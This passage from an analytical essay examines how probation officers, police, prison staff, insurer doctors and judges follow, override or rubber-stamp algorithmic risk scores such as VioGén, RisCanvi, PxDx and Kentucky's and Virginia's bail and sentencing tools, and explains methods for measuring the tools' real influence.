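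An officer could have consulted the score before a meeting, and many meetings may have involved no planning, so officers didn't necessarily ignore the score 68 times out of 69. Viljoen and Vincent describe a later study by Viglione in which only 6% of 243 interactions between officers and probationers included case planning. A planning tool has little chance to influence meetings without planning. The problem seems to be how the agencies organized supervision as much as officers' attitudes to the tool.

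Other research falls between these results. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, a systematic review, describes an earlier analysis of 14 studies that examined whether professionals used risk assessments to manage risk. More than 70% did in two of the studies, and fewer than half did in four others. Use also depended on the task. In one study, 80% of staff used a tool to guide referrals to services, but only 42% used it to plan a prisoner's return to the community. Orlikowski's explanation fits this pattern well, because the same people gave the same tool a different role in each task.

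### Evidence of input adjustment

The clearest figures on input adjustment come from Schaefer and Williamson's small Australian survey, *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools* (2018). They emailed 125 probation and parole staff, and 75 replied. According to Colorado Probation's summary for practitioners, which has the same title, a quarter of the respondents, or about 19 people, said they had minimized, exaggerated or manipulated assessment information. A third said they had completed assessments carelessly. More than half had made decisions stricter or more lenient than the tool recommended.

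These figures show that some staff adjust inputs, but not how often they do it or whether they usually push scores up or down. They also count adjustments made for honest and dishonest reasons together. One officer might lower a score to avoid extra work, while another lowers it because the form has no place for a fact that clearly matters.

Staff who felt a sense of accomplishment at work had almost half the odds of manipulating data, but they were more likely to decide which of a person's problems to address without consulting the assessment. Ignoring a tool and falsifying its inputs therefore seem to be separate habits, and managers who suppress one may encourage the other. An officer who can freely disregard a score has little reason to change it. If the agency starts requiring a written justification for every override, changing an answer on the form becomes easier than overriding the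 score. The override rate would then probably fall, and the number of scores just below the cutoff would rise.

The Australian survey also offers some support for Lipsky. Emotionally exhausted staff were 2.5 times as likely to use the tools improperly, and Schaefer and Williamson suggest that heavy workloads may prevent officers from completing assessments as designed. But exhaustion can have many causes besides workload, and the survey covered 75 people at a single point in time.

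Scarce time can't be the whole explanation. Miller and Maloney identify other factors that may explain compliance, including officers' belief in the tools, agency monitoring and training, whether staff felt the agency treated them fairly, and how much confidence the agency projected in its tool. If agencies that projected more confidence had more compliant staff, as seems likely, that fits poorly with Meyer and Rowan's theory, which associates elaborate displays of confidence with procedures that have little connection to the work.

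### Whether the gap has to grow

Most of these surveys were conducted at a single point in time, so they can't show whether a gap existed from the start or grew later. Schaefer and Williamson found more noncompliance among staff with longer tenure. These staff may have drifted from the plan over time, or they may have learned the job before the tool arrived and never accepted it.

Studies that followed an institution for years have found both declining and stable use of tools. Viljoen and Vincent cite an 80-bed psychiatric facility where only two units still used their risk tool routinely after five years. At another institution, staff continued to assess each patient about three times a year for a decade. Drift is evidently not inevitable, although a steady number of assessments doesn't show whether clinicians acted on them.

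A change that looks like drift can have a harmless explanation. In one study in the same review, staff at first needed about an hour to rate a tool's items, but only 15 to 30 minutes after six months. They may have become more skilled, started taking shortcuts, or both. To find out, a researcher would have to check the accuracy of the ratings as well as the time they took.

Officers do not always end up abandoning a tool, and Pennsylvania is the best example. Its juvenile probation offices introduced a risk and needs questionnaire and supported it for years with policies and training. Researchers studied it from 2015 to 2018 through interviews and observation in five counties and a statewide survey (Miller and Maloney, 2020, *Probation officers' Compliance with the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI)*). Officers in the five counties tended to like the tool, complete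 it and apply it in their work, according to *Assessing Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory Implementation Outcomes* (2021), though implementation was further along in some offices than in others.

Miller and Palmer gave Pennsylvania officers invented cases and asked what they would do. Their decisions generally matched the young person's risk and needs, but they often chose services for low-risk clients, contrary to the model, and the type of offense also influenced their choices. Officers may answer a survey more carefully than they act with a full caseload, so their actual compliance is probably no higher than these results suggest.

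Management appears to explain part of Pennsylvania's success. Miller and Maloney (2020) found, in *Facilitators of Practitioner Adherence to a Risk/Need Assessment Tool*, that leadership and office climate predicted adherence in the statewide survey, mostly through their effects on other factors. Officers' attitudes also mattered, and quality checks on their decisions predicted some kinds of adherence but not others. Pennsylvania's experience is evidence against a strong version of Meyer and Rowan's theory, because a reform with obvious public appeal was inspected and actually used.

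Pennsylvania may be unusual, however. The handbook chapter *Probation Decision-Making* (2024) still describes adherence to the evidence on risk assessment in community supervision as relatively weak.

### What the explanations predict about software

If Lipsky's explanation is right, busy staff will do whatever takes the least effort, which can mean relying on a system too much or using it too little. Setting aside a probation tool saves time because the officer doesn't have to complete the form or arrange the services it points to. In the earlier benefits example, following the software saves time because signing is quick and overriding is slow. Lack of time may also help explain why staff in Polish job centres seldom changed the category that software assigned to an unemployed person.

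Meyer and Rowan's explanation can also predict either result, depending on which part of the arrangement exists to satisfy outsiders. If a funder wants to see an evidence-based tool, the tool may become ceremonial, and staff will ignore its scores. Oversight may become nominal when a law requires a human reviewer, because the review is then the ceremonial part and staff will sign whatever the software recommends.

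| Explanation | Likely departure with a risk score | When the gap appears | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsky: rationing effort | Over-reliance if following is quicker, under-use if ignoring is quicker | As soon as time is short | Equal shortcuts at high and low workloads |
| Meyer and Rowan: decoupling | Under-use of a ceremonial tool, or nominal review of a trusted one | From the start | Close inspection and real use of a tool adopted for appearances |
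| Snook: practical drift | Over-reliance if the score is usually right | Gradually, without new rules | A gap as large in the first month as in the third year |
| Vaughan: normalization of deviance | Over-reliance, as staff accept known errors | Gradually, through recorded exceptions | Growing exceptions that nobody discussed |
| Orlikowski: technology-in-practice | Any, including repurposing | From first use, and changing with practice | Similar use by groups with very different incentives |

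More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. An office might buy a tool to satisfy a funder, give staff too little time to use it, and then drift further from the plan as nothing goes visibly wrong. Drift can also lead to under-use, as when Kentucky judges returned to old habits after a law required them to consider risk scores. Snook's explanation fits the timing of that change, but it doesn't explain why the judges went back to their own judgment instead of relying more on the score.

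None of these authors studied software that recommends a decision about an individual. Lipsky wrote about overstretched public services, Meyer and Rowan about formal organizations in general, and Snook and Vaughan about written procedures and engineering standards. Orlikowski did study software, but the program, Lotus Notes, did not make recommendations.

The probation studies come closer, but their definition of success doesn't account for over-reliance. Miller and Maloney's most compliant group completed the tools carefully and tended to use them for decisions. An officer who followed every score, even when other evidence in the file contradicted it, could belong to that group. To identify such officers, the researchers would have needed to know when the scores were wrong.

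Probation officers also usually enter the ratings themselves, so they can adjust the result. Software that draws its data automatically from tax or benefit records removes much of that opportunity and the hour of form-filling that makes staff resent a tool. Under-use and input adjustment may well be less common with such software than in probation, and over-reliance more common.

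## Counts of how often staff override the system

The probation surveys relied on officers' accounts of their own work. Override counts come from the system's records, so they are easier to collect and harder to embellish. The best-known count is from Spain, where police are said to accept the risk score in about 95% of cases.

### Where Spain's 95% comes from

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer interviews the woman, consults other sources where possible, and fills in a form, which had 35 indicators in the 2019 version. A formula adds up the weighted answers and converts the total into a risk level. Until 2025 the levels were "not appreciated" (no particular risk detected), low, medium, high and extreme. Police occasionally phone a woman rated low risk and guard one rated extreme risk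 around the clock, so overriding the rating changes how much protection a woman gets.

Once the form is complete, the software summarizes the answers and prompts the officer to agree or disagree with the result. Agreement is "on the order of 95%", according to González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018), in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book the ministry published. Their source is a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona, whom the book also credits as a collaborator. Two accounts that are more critical of the system, AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), rely on the same 2014 research.

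Officials gave the same figure to the New York Times for a 2024 investigation, which The Star reprinted. The article doesn't give the period the figure covers, so officials may have made a new count or remembered the old one.

The difference matters because the tool has changed. When the thesis appeared, police were using version 3.1 of the form, and the ministry has since introduced new versions in 2016, 2019 and 2025. In 2015, 68% of active cases were at the lowest risk level, according to figures that Eticas compiled from government bulletins. By 2021, 45% were, and the share at medium risk had doubled to 12%. Officers are unlikely to have agreed with all these versions at the same rate, so the 95% is best treated as an estimate for the early 2010s.

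Eticas also misstates the figure in one passage, writing that "95% of police officers" left the score alone, when the original figure is a share of assessments. If every officer changed one score in 20, the agreement rate would be 95%. It would also be 95% if one officer in 20 changed every score and the rest changed none, which would be much more worrying.

### Whether officers could only raise the score

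Accounts differ on what officers were allowed to do. González Álvarez and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an officer who disagrees with the system can assign whichever level they consider appropriate and give reasons. Eticas wrote in 2022 that officers could only raise the level. The rule may have changed, perhaps with the new protocol of 2019. If so, the override rate that people now quote alongside the raise-only rule dates from a period when officers could also lower the level.

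Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, describes a case in which officers lowered the algorithm's score, and over which Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry in 2020. A woman had reported her husband to the Civil Guard, and the algorithm rated her risk as low. The officers recorded it as "not appreciated" without further inquiries. A judge cited that rating when refusing her a protection order, and her husband killed her a month later.

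This appears to be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, who died near Seville in 2016. In The Star's article, VioGén itself gave the lowest rating and the officers failed to correct it, but in the court's version, as Del Pozo Pérez reports it, the officers overrode a bad score and made it worse. The two versions support opposite lessons about human review.

The court also found that the officers had left important facts out of the form. The husband had a record of violence against women, the children had witnessed the attack, and the woman had reported sexual violence. The score would have been much higher with those facts included. If the officers had accepted the "low" result, the case would have counted as agreement with the system, even though their own omissions had produced the score.

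A rule that allows only increases also makes it harder to tell whether an officer who kept a score agreed with it. Suppose that in 1,000 assessments the evidence shows 30 scores to be too low and 40 too high. A perfectly careful officer would raise the 30 but could not lower the 40. The override rate would be 3%, and the other 97% would include 40 scores that the officer knew were wrong. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since unnecessary protection is a much smaller mistake than a missed threat.

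### Repeat violence, homicides and the ministry's defense

About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at the lowest level and 14% of those it rated as low risk later reported further harm, according to ministry figures in The Star. Those two levels covered 83% of the 92,000 active cases in 2024.

By then, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose those women's scores. The Times instead examined judicial reports on 98 such killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56%) at one of its two lowest risk levels.

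None of these figures gives VioGén's error rate. A low-risk rating estimates probability, so it may have been accurate for the group even if 14% of low-risk women suffer further violence. Police protection also changes the outcome. The homicide figure is less damning than it first appears, because between 87% and 94% of active cases from 2015 to 2021 were at the two lowest levels, and women at those levels seem to have been killed less often than their share of cases would suggest. This comparison is rough, because the killings cover a longer period and a woman's level changes over time, but it suggests that the score carries some information about lethal danger.

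The score is still far from reliable. AlgorithmWatch reports a 2017 study by VioGén's developers that measured the score's accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with repeat violence has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and VioGén's was between 0.658 and 0.8. Officers therefore have many mistakes to catch, at least when they know something the form does not cover.

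The ministry told the Times that analyzing the risk scores of murdered women is misleading, because some died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. It said that only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. It credited VioGén with helping to reduce violence. The fall is large, but Spain introduced a nationwide system of police protection and follow-up at the same time, so these figures don't show how much the algorithm contributed, or whether officers' reviews contributed at all.

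Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential audit, but the ministry never accepted or gave Eticas the original data. Eticas instead interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some had arrived in shock straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to the hospital. About a third never learned their risk level.

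Eticas found the women through a survivors' foundation and acknowledges that it can't generalize from so few. It still writes that the problems produced "poor or biased inputs in 80% of the cases", which an interviewee's account of a confusing question can't establish. It also infers from the 95% that officers are relying on the system instead of their own judgment. They may be, but the rate alone doesn't show it. The interviews are more useful as evidence of how a wrong answer can get into the form. Once it has, the officer who entered it is unlikely to notice anything odd about the score.

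### The 2025 redesign

The ministry has since replaced the protocol. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect on June 30, 2025, says that the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. A later paragraph, however, allows officers to raise the result but not lower it, and only because of signs of danger that the form's indicators don't reflect.

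That second condition is sensible because, as the payslip example showed, a reviewer is most useful when they have information the software lacks. Under this wording, an officer's hunch that the formula gives jealousy too little weight is not grounds for an override.

The new protocol also removes the "not appreciated" level. The ministry explains that the name did not fit, because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. Four levels remain, the lowest of which is "low".

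Another provision could affect future override counts. Officers may complete the initial form as many times as necessary before sending the file to court, within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the file. The purpose is to replace "don't know" answers as information comes in, which should improve the assessments. But an officer who dislikes a result can also keep changing the answers until the result changes. The final record would show agreement with the system in either case. An auditor would need the earlier versions and the reasons for each change to tell whether the officer had learned something new, such as from a new witness, or had adjusted the inputs to get a different result.

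### RisCanvi, and agreeing with one's own answers

Catalonia has its own police and does not use VioGén for these cases, but its prisons use a risk tool called RisCanvi. It estimates, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to commit another violent offense or break the conditions of temporary leave, and its results inform decisions about leave and parole. An official has said that staff agree with it at least 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a dated count with a stated number of cases, because it is a round figure from someone with an interest in the system.

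With both RisCanvi and VioGén, the staff who accept or reject the result have usually helped to enter the information behind it, which probably raises agreement. A psychologist who has just recorded that a prisoner is impulsive, violent and without family support will rarely be surprised by a high score. Agreement may then show only that the formula and the psychologist's judgment give similar results from the same answers. The psychologist's review is a less independent check than one by a colleague who reads the file before seeing the score.

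Override rates vary between settings. Staff in Polish job centers changed even fewer of their system's results, while American judges have often departed from their pretrial tools' recommendations.

### Two offices with the same override rate

The formula from the benefits example also works for all of a tool's mistakes, including those that nobody could find in the file. With *e* as the tool's error rate, *s* as the share of errors caught and *f* as the share of correct recommendations overridden, it becomes

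override rate = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Two hypothetical offices each handle 10,000 cases with the same tool, which is wrong in 500 cases at each office, so *e* is 5%. Staff in the first office override exactly those 500, while staff in the second override 500 at random. On average, 25 of the random overrides (5%) reject a wrong recommendation, and the other 475 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

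| | First office | Second office | No review at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Tool errors caught | 500 | 25 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 950 | 500 |

Both offices would report that staff followed the tool in 95% of cases, even though review eliminated errors in the first office and nearly doubled them in the second. The second office would make fewer errors with no review at all. A manager who worried about rubber-stamping and told staff to override at least 5% of cases could easily cause the same increase in errors in an office that previously had no review.

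The formula does put an upper limit on the share of errors that staff catch. Since *f* can't be negative, that share can't exceed the override rate divided by *e*. If a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and staff override 5%, they catch at most a quarter of its errors, even if every override is correct. A low override rate can therefore prove that a review is failing if other evidence shows that the tool makes many mistakes.

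In Spain, nobody has published how often the evidence available to the police showed that a woman's score was too low. If this happened in one assessment in ten, an override rate of 5% would mean that officers missed at least half of these women. If it happened in one in 50, the same rate could mean that officers caught every case and also raised some other scores out of caution.

An auditor who can't estimate *e* could still learn a good deal by checking whether the overrides were correct. Every override is correct in the first office but only one in 20 is in the second, so carefully rereading perhaps 50 overridden cases would easily distinguish the two. To find errors that staff had missed, the auditor would also have to reread a sample of accepted cases or insert seeded ones.

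### Seconds per claim

Review time is a second kind of count, and it can sometimes show whether staff check the system's output, which the override rate alone doesn't reveal. In March 2023 the news organization ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis. If they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

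At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the catch rate *s* must have been close to zero for any error that only the record would reveal, whatever the override rate was. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches of 50.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool that matched codes to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. The last point is true, but patients could still receive unexpected bills. A doctor's signature adds no medical judgment if the decision only requires comparing two codes, which the software has already done, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a decision that does require medical judgment.

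Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that it had used an algorithm to make decisions it had promised doctors would make. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would violate the law, and made no finding about how the doctors worked.

The 1.2-second average covers only denials, so it excludes any claim that a doctor examined at length and then decided to pay. A few of the denials may also have been reviewed carefully while the rest were processed in bulk. The distribution of times would be more informative, especially the share of cases in which the reviewer opened the file at all. Long times are much weaker evidence than short ones, because a claim left open during lunch produces the same log entry as an hour of careful reading.

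### When the tool moves toward the staff

All these counts measure how often staff agree or disagree with a tool that is assumed to stay the same. Agreement can also rise because someone changes the tool, as happened with the one used by U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

From 2013, ICE officers across the country used the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain people during their deportation cases. It scored each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended detention or release. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), a study of ICE's own records, legal scholars Robert Koulish and Kate Evans describe how the agency repeatedly altered the scoring to bring the recommendations closer to its officers' existing practice of detaining most people. In 2017 ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release.

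In an invented example, a tool recommends releasing 200 of 1,000 people and detaining the other 800. Officers detain all of the 800 and also 150 of the 200, so they agree with the tool in 850 cases, or 85%. The agency then removes the tool's option to recommend release. Of the next 1,000 people, officers again detain 950 and release 50. Agreement rises to 95% even though the officers' behavior hasn't changed, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that they had come to trust the tool or had stopped thinking for themselves.

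ICE's changes also made the tool useless as a check on officers. Before, officers at least had to record an override when they detained someone the tool had recommended releasing. Once the tool could no longer recommend release, detaining a low-risk person did not count as an override.

Smaller and better-intentioned changes can have a similar effect on the numbers. Before Spain's 2025 redesign, raising a woman's risk from "not appreciated" to "low" counted as an override. Under the new protocol the woman starts at "low", so an officer who makes the same judgment no longer overrides the system. If the ministry publishes a new agreement rate, it will not be comparable with the old 95% unless analysts first merge the two lowest levels in the earlier data.

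## Court records before and after risk scores were introduced

Override counts begin only once a tool is in use, so they can't show what staff would have decided without it. Court records provide some evidence of this because they include bail decisions and sentences from long before courts adopted risk scores. Researchers can compare judges' decisions before and after a score was introduced, and can compare defendants who scored just above and just below a cutoff.

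### Kentucky's default and its fading effect

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. One common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who faced drug and gun charges in 2018. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

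Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. From March 2011 to mid-2013 it used a sheet of 12 questions, worth up to 24 points, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or face another arrest. A pending case added seven points. A past failure to appear in court, a misdemeanor record and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the "moderate" range. If the same defendant also couldn't show a sufficient means of support, the total rose to 14, which was "high" risk. Judges saw only the risk level.

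Before June 2011, the officer who briefed the judge could mention the defendant's risk level but didn't have to, and no rule tied it to a decision. A new law, House Bill 463, then required judges to consider the risk level and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), the officer presented the case by phone, the judge decided within minutes, and saying "flight risk" was enough of a reason.

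*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied the law's effects using records of more than a million Kentucky cases. If judges had always followed the default, 90% of defendants would have been released without money bail at the first decision, but 29% were. Even if all of those releases went to low- and moderate-risk defendants, judges overrode the default for more than two-thirds of the people it covered. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), a policy brief, reports that the median Kentucky judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail.

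The override rate was high partly because the default recommended release without money bail for many more defendants than judges had been releasing. According to Albright, judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail in the months before the law. To match that rate, legislators would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, but they chose scores below 14. A lower cutoff would probably have produced far fewer overrides even if judges had behaved the same way.

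The law changed decisions at first. The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, which Stevenson described as judges "going back to their prior ways."

| Period | Release without money bail, compared with before the law | Source and coverage |
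|---|---|---|
| First months after June 2011 | 13 points higher | The Intercept, on Stevenson's study of defendants generally |
| Average, June 2011 to June 2013 | 15 points higher | Albright, low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones |
| Beginning of 2016 | Less than 6.5 points higher | The Intercept, on Stevenson's study of defendants generally |

The samples differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But if the increase still averaged 15 points over the first two years, much of the decline must have come later. Kentucky stopped using the 2011 score sheet in mid-2013, so old habits may not be the only explanation for the decline.

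Simple before-and-after comparisons in Kentucky have another weakness, because House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Some of the people judges would have released most readily may therefore never have reached a judge, which would make judges look stricter than they were. Albright removed those offenses from the data to avoid this problem.

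### Virginia and the jump at a cutoff

A judge who follows a recommendation might have made the same decision without it, but Virginia's sentencing records allow researchers to estimate how much risk scores changed sentencing. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, for offenders who scored below a cutoff. Judges still made the final decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations. They detected no resulting improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

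One method in this research is *regression discontinuity*, which looks for a sudden change in decisions at a cutoff. High scorers tend to have worse records and would receive harsher sentences even without a score, so comparing all of them with all low scorers would not isolate the score's effect. Two offenders who are one point apart are much more alike, but if the cutoff falls between them, the guidelines recommend diversion for only one.

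The researcher calculates the share of offenders incarcerated at each score, then fits one line to the shares just below the cutoff and another to those just above it. The researcher extends both lines to the cutoff and measures the gap between them. Suppose the line from below reaches 70% there and the line from above reaches 76%. The offenders' underlying risk should hardly change at the cutoff, so the six-percentage-point gap is an estimate of the recommendation's effect.

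The levels in that example are invented, but the gap is about the size of the real one. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), a draft with the same title as the published study, reports that offenders just below the cutoff were about 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23% shorter. In Stevenson and Doleac (2023), the study's *Online Appendix*, the difference in sentence length is about 1.75 months, in a group of 9,404 offenders whose average sentence was just under 11 months.

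The method fails if something else changes at the cutoff, or if staff can move people across it by adjusting inputs. If officials lowered by a point the scores of defendants they sympathized with, the group just below the cutoff would include people whom judges would have spared anyway, and the gap would exaggerate the recommendation's influence. Researchers therefore check whether cases cluster just below the cutoff and whether characteristics such as age or criminal record change abruptly there. An agency with good records could repeat the whole test every year.

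The six-point gap means the recommendation had a small influence on judges' decisions. The gap would have been zero if judges had ignored the recommendation, and 100 points if they had diverted everyone below the cutoff and incarcerated everyone above it.

Agreement with the recommendations was much higher than this gap. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion were diverted, according to the 2019 draft, and the 2018 brief puts the rate at about 40% for the median judge. The gap applies only to offenders near the cutoff, while the 40% covers everyone below it, so the gap can't simply be subtracted from the 40%. Still, many of those diversions probably went to people whom the judge would have diverted without a score, so an auditor who treated 40% compliance as the score's influence would overstate that influence.

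Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that use varied widely between judges and that their attitudes were divided.

### The same number of people in jail

A score can influence individual sentences without changing the total. To measure the total effect, Stevenson and Doleac used a method called *difference-in-differences*, comparing how outcomes changed for eligible and ineligible offenders after scoring was introduced. If incarceration falls by three points for the eligible group and by two points for the other, the estimated effect of the score is a fall of one point, because the two-point fall is taken as what would have happened without the score.

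In one version of the analysis in the appendix, covering 64,594 offenders, incarceration rose by one point relative to the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.9. This estimate is consistent with no effect, but it is hard to square with a fall of much more than half a point. Judges seem to have incarcerated fewer low scorers and more high scorers.

Virginia also had a separate score for sex offenders, which the guidelines used only to authorize longer sentences for those at high risk. Yet the 2019 draft found that sentences for sex offenders fell overall, because they rose for those with high scores but fell by more for those with low scores. One explanation in the draft is that judges may face public anger if they are lenient to someone who reoffends, and a low score helps them defend the decision. If so, judges were using the score to justify leniency, a purpose not in the guidelines.

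### Separating a recommendation from a prediction

The jump in Virginia could have two causes. An offender just below the cutoff has a low-risk rating, which may change the judge's estimate of the danger, and a recommendation, which may change the judge's decision even if that estimate stays the same. Most courts introduce the two together, but Kentucky already had the rating when it added the recommendation, so Albright could separate their effects.

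Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout this period, defendants with 13 points were rated "moderate" risk and those with 14 were rated "high" risk. Only the recommendation changed. From June 2011, it applied to defendants with 13 points but not to those with 14.

Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The recommendation did not exist yet, so this gap reflects the "moderate" label and a difference in criminal records. Defendants just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is Albright's first estimate of the recommendation's own effect. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase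 of about 40%.

This first estimate may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. If some judges had never heard the level before June 2011, part of the increase would be the effect of hearing it. To check this, Albright looked at the boundary between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. The jump there before and after the law implied that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases.

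As a rough calculation, suppose the label caused the entire earlier gap of 6.5 points. Because a fifth of judges never heard it, its effect if all of them had would be about 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). Subtracting this from the later gap of 12.7 points leaves 4.6 points for the recommendation, a relative increase of about 29%. Albright's current abstract accordingly gives a range of 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff.

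The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the law, so the earlier gap is much less precise than the later one. Another test in the paper, which avoids the problem of unheard labels, covers people charged with misdemeanors who had no pending cases, convictions or missed court dates. A judge would learn nothing new from a "low" label for these people, but they became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail after the law.

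### Why a recommendation might matter

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In a simplified version of the paper's model, a judge compares the expected costs of two decisions and sets money bail if

*p* × *m* > *q* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or face another arrest, and *m* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *d* is the burden on the judge of detaining someone. In the model, nobody blames a judge for misconduct by a defendant who had to post bail.

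Suppose *p* is 0.15, *m* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 2. The judge's expected loss is 1.5 from leniency and 1 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, *m* might fall to 6. The expected loss from leniency is then only 0.9, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's view of the risk hasn't changed.

Kentucky's results fit this model, but they would also fit a judge who followed the default out of respect for the legislature. The data don't measure judges' fear of criticism, but they establish fairly well that the recommendation had an effect separate from the prediction's, whatever the judges' motive.

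The same may be true of the ICE detention tool. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, which found that release rates fell by half after ICE removed the recommendation to release. Removing that option seems to have reduced releases as well as inflated the agreement rate, although ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

In Albright's 2024 version of the paper, Black defendants benefited less from Kentucky's default recommendation than white defendants with the same score, even though the recommendation was the same for both. The main reason was that judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it.

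### Whether judges' overrides are mistakes

None of these results shows whether judges were wrong to depart from the recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examine this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail decisions from a large mid-Atlantic city. They conclude that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

A judge might override a tool simply because they prefer to release more or fewer people than its cutoff implies. That preference isn't a prediction error. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues set it aside by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, the algorithm hypothetically releases the 700 with the lowest scores. The judge does worse if more of the judge's 700 than the algorithm's miss court or are arrested again.

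However, the judge had jailed some of the 700 defendants the algorithm selected, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The study gets around this by using the near-random assignment of cases, which gives every judge a similar mix of defendants.

Among defendants with scores below some cutoff, one judge might release 80%, of whom 12% commit misconduct. A more lenient judge might release 90%, of whom 13% commit misconduct. If that trend continues in a straight line, releasing everyone below the cutoff would produce a misconduct rate of 14%. This estimate covers the whole group, including defendants whom a particular judge detained. It depends on the straight-line assumption, though Angelova and colleagues report similar results with other ways of extending the trend.

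On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who beat the algorithm seem to have made good use of information it lacked, and they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The study found that most judges are worse than the algorithm at ranking defendants by risk. The 90% is a share of judges, not the share of overrides that were wrong. Because the study moves the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge, it provides little evidence about whether the city's official cutoff was sensible.

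Sentencing in Virginia offers a reason not to treat overrides as mistakes. Young offenders receive high risk scores because youth strongly predicts reoffending, but courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy. According to the appendix, young offenders received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders with the same risk score, recommended sentence under the guidelines and judge. A researcher who cares only about predicting crime would call this an error, but a judge could reasonably consider it just, because a sentence is supposed to reflect how much punishment someone deserves as well as the danger they pose.

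The 2019 draft estimates that actual use of the score raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that full compliance would have raised it by 15. According to the published study, strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall, but this result depends on how adherence is defined. In four alternative simulations in the appendix, average sentences always became shorter, while the effect on the share of offenders incarcerated ranged from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of nearly 5.

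Virginia's judges also lost little predictive information when they disregarded the score. Its AUC, the accuracy measure used earlier for VioGén, was 0.579, while a coin toss would score 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with far more data, and its AUC was still only 0.591. They point out that low-level nonviolent offenders resemble one another, which makes it hard for any tool to distinguish between them.

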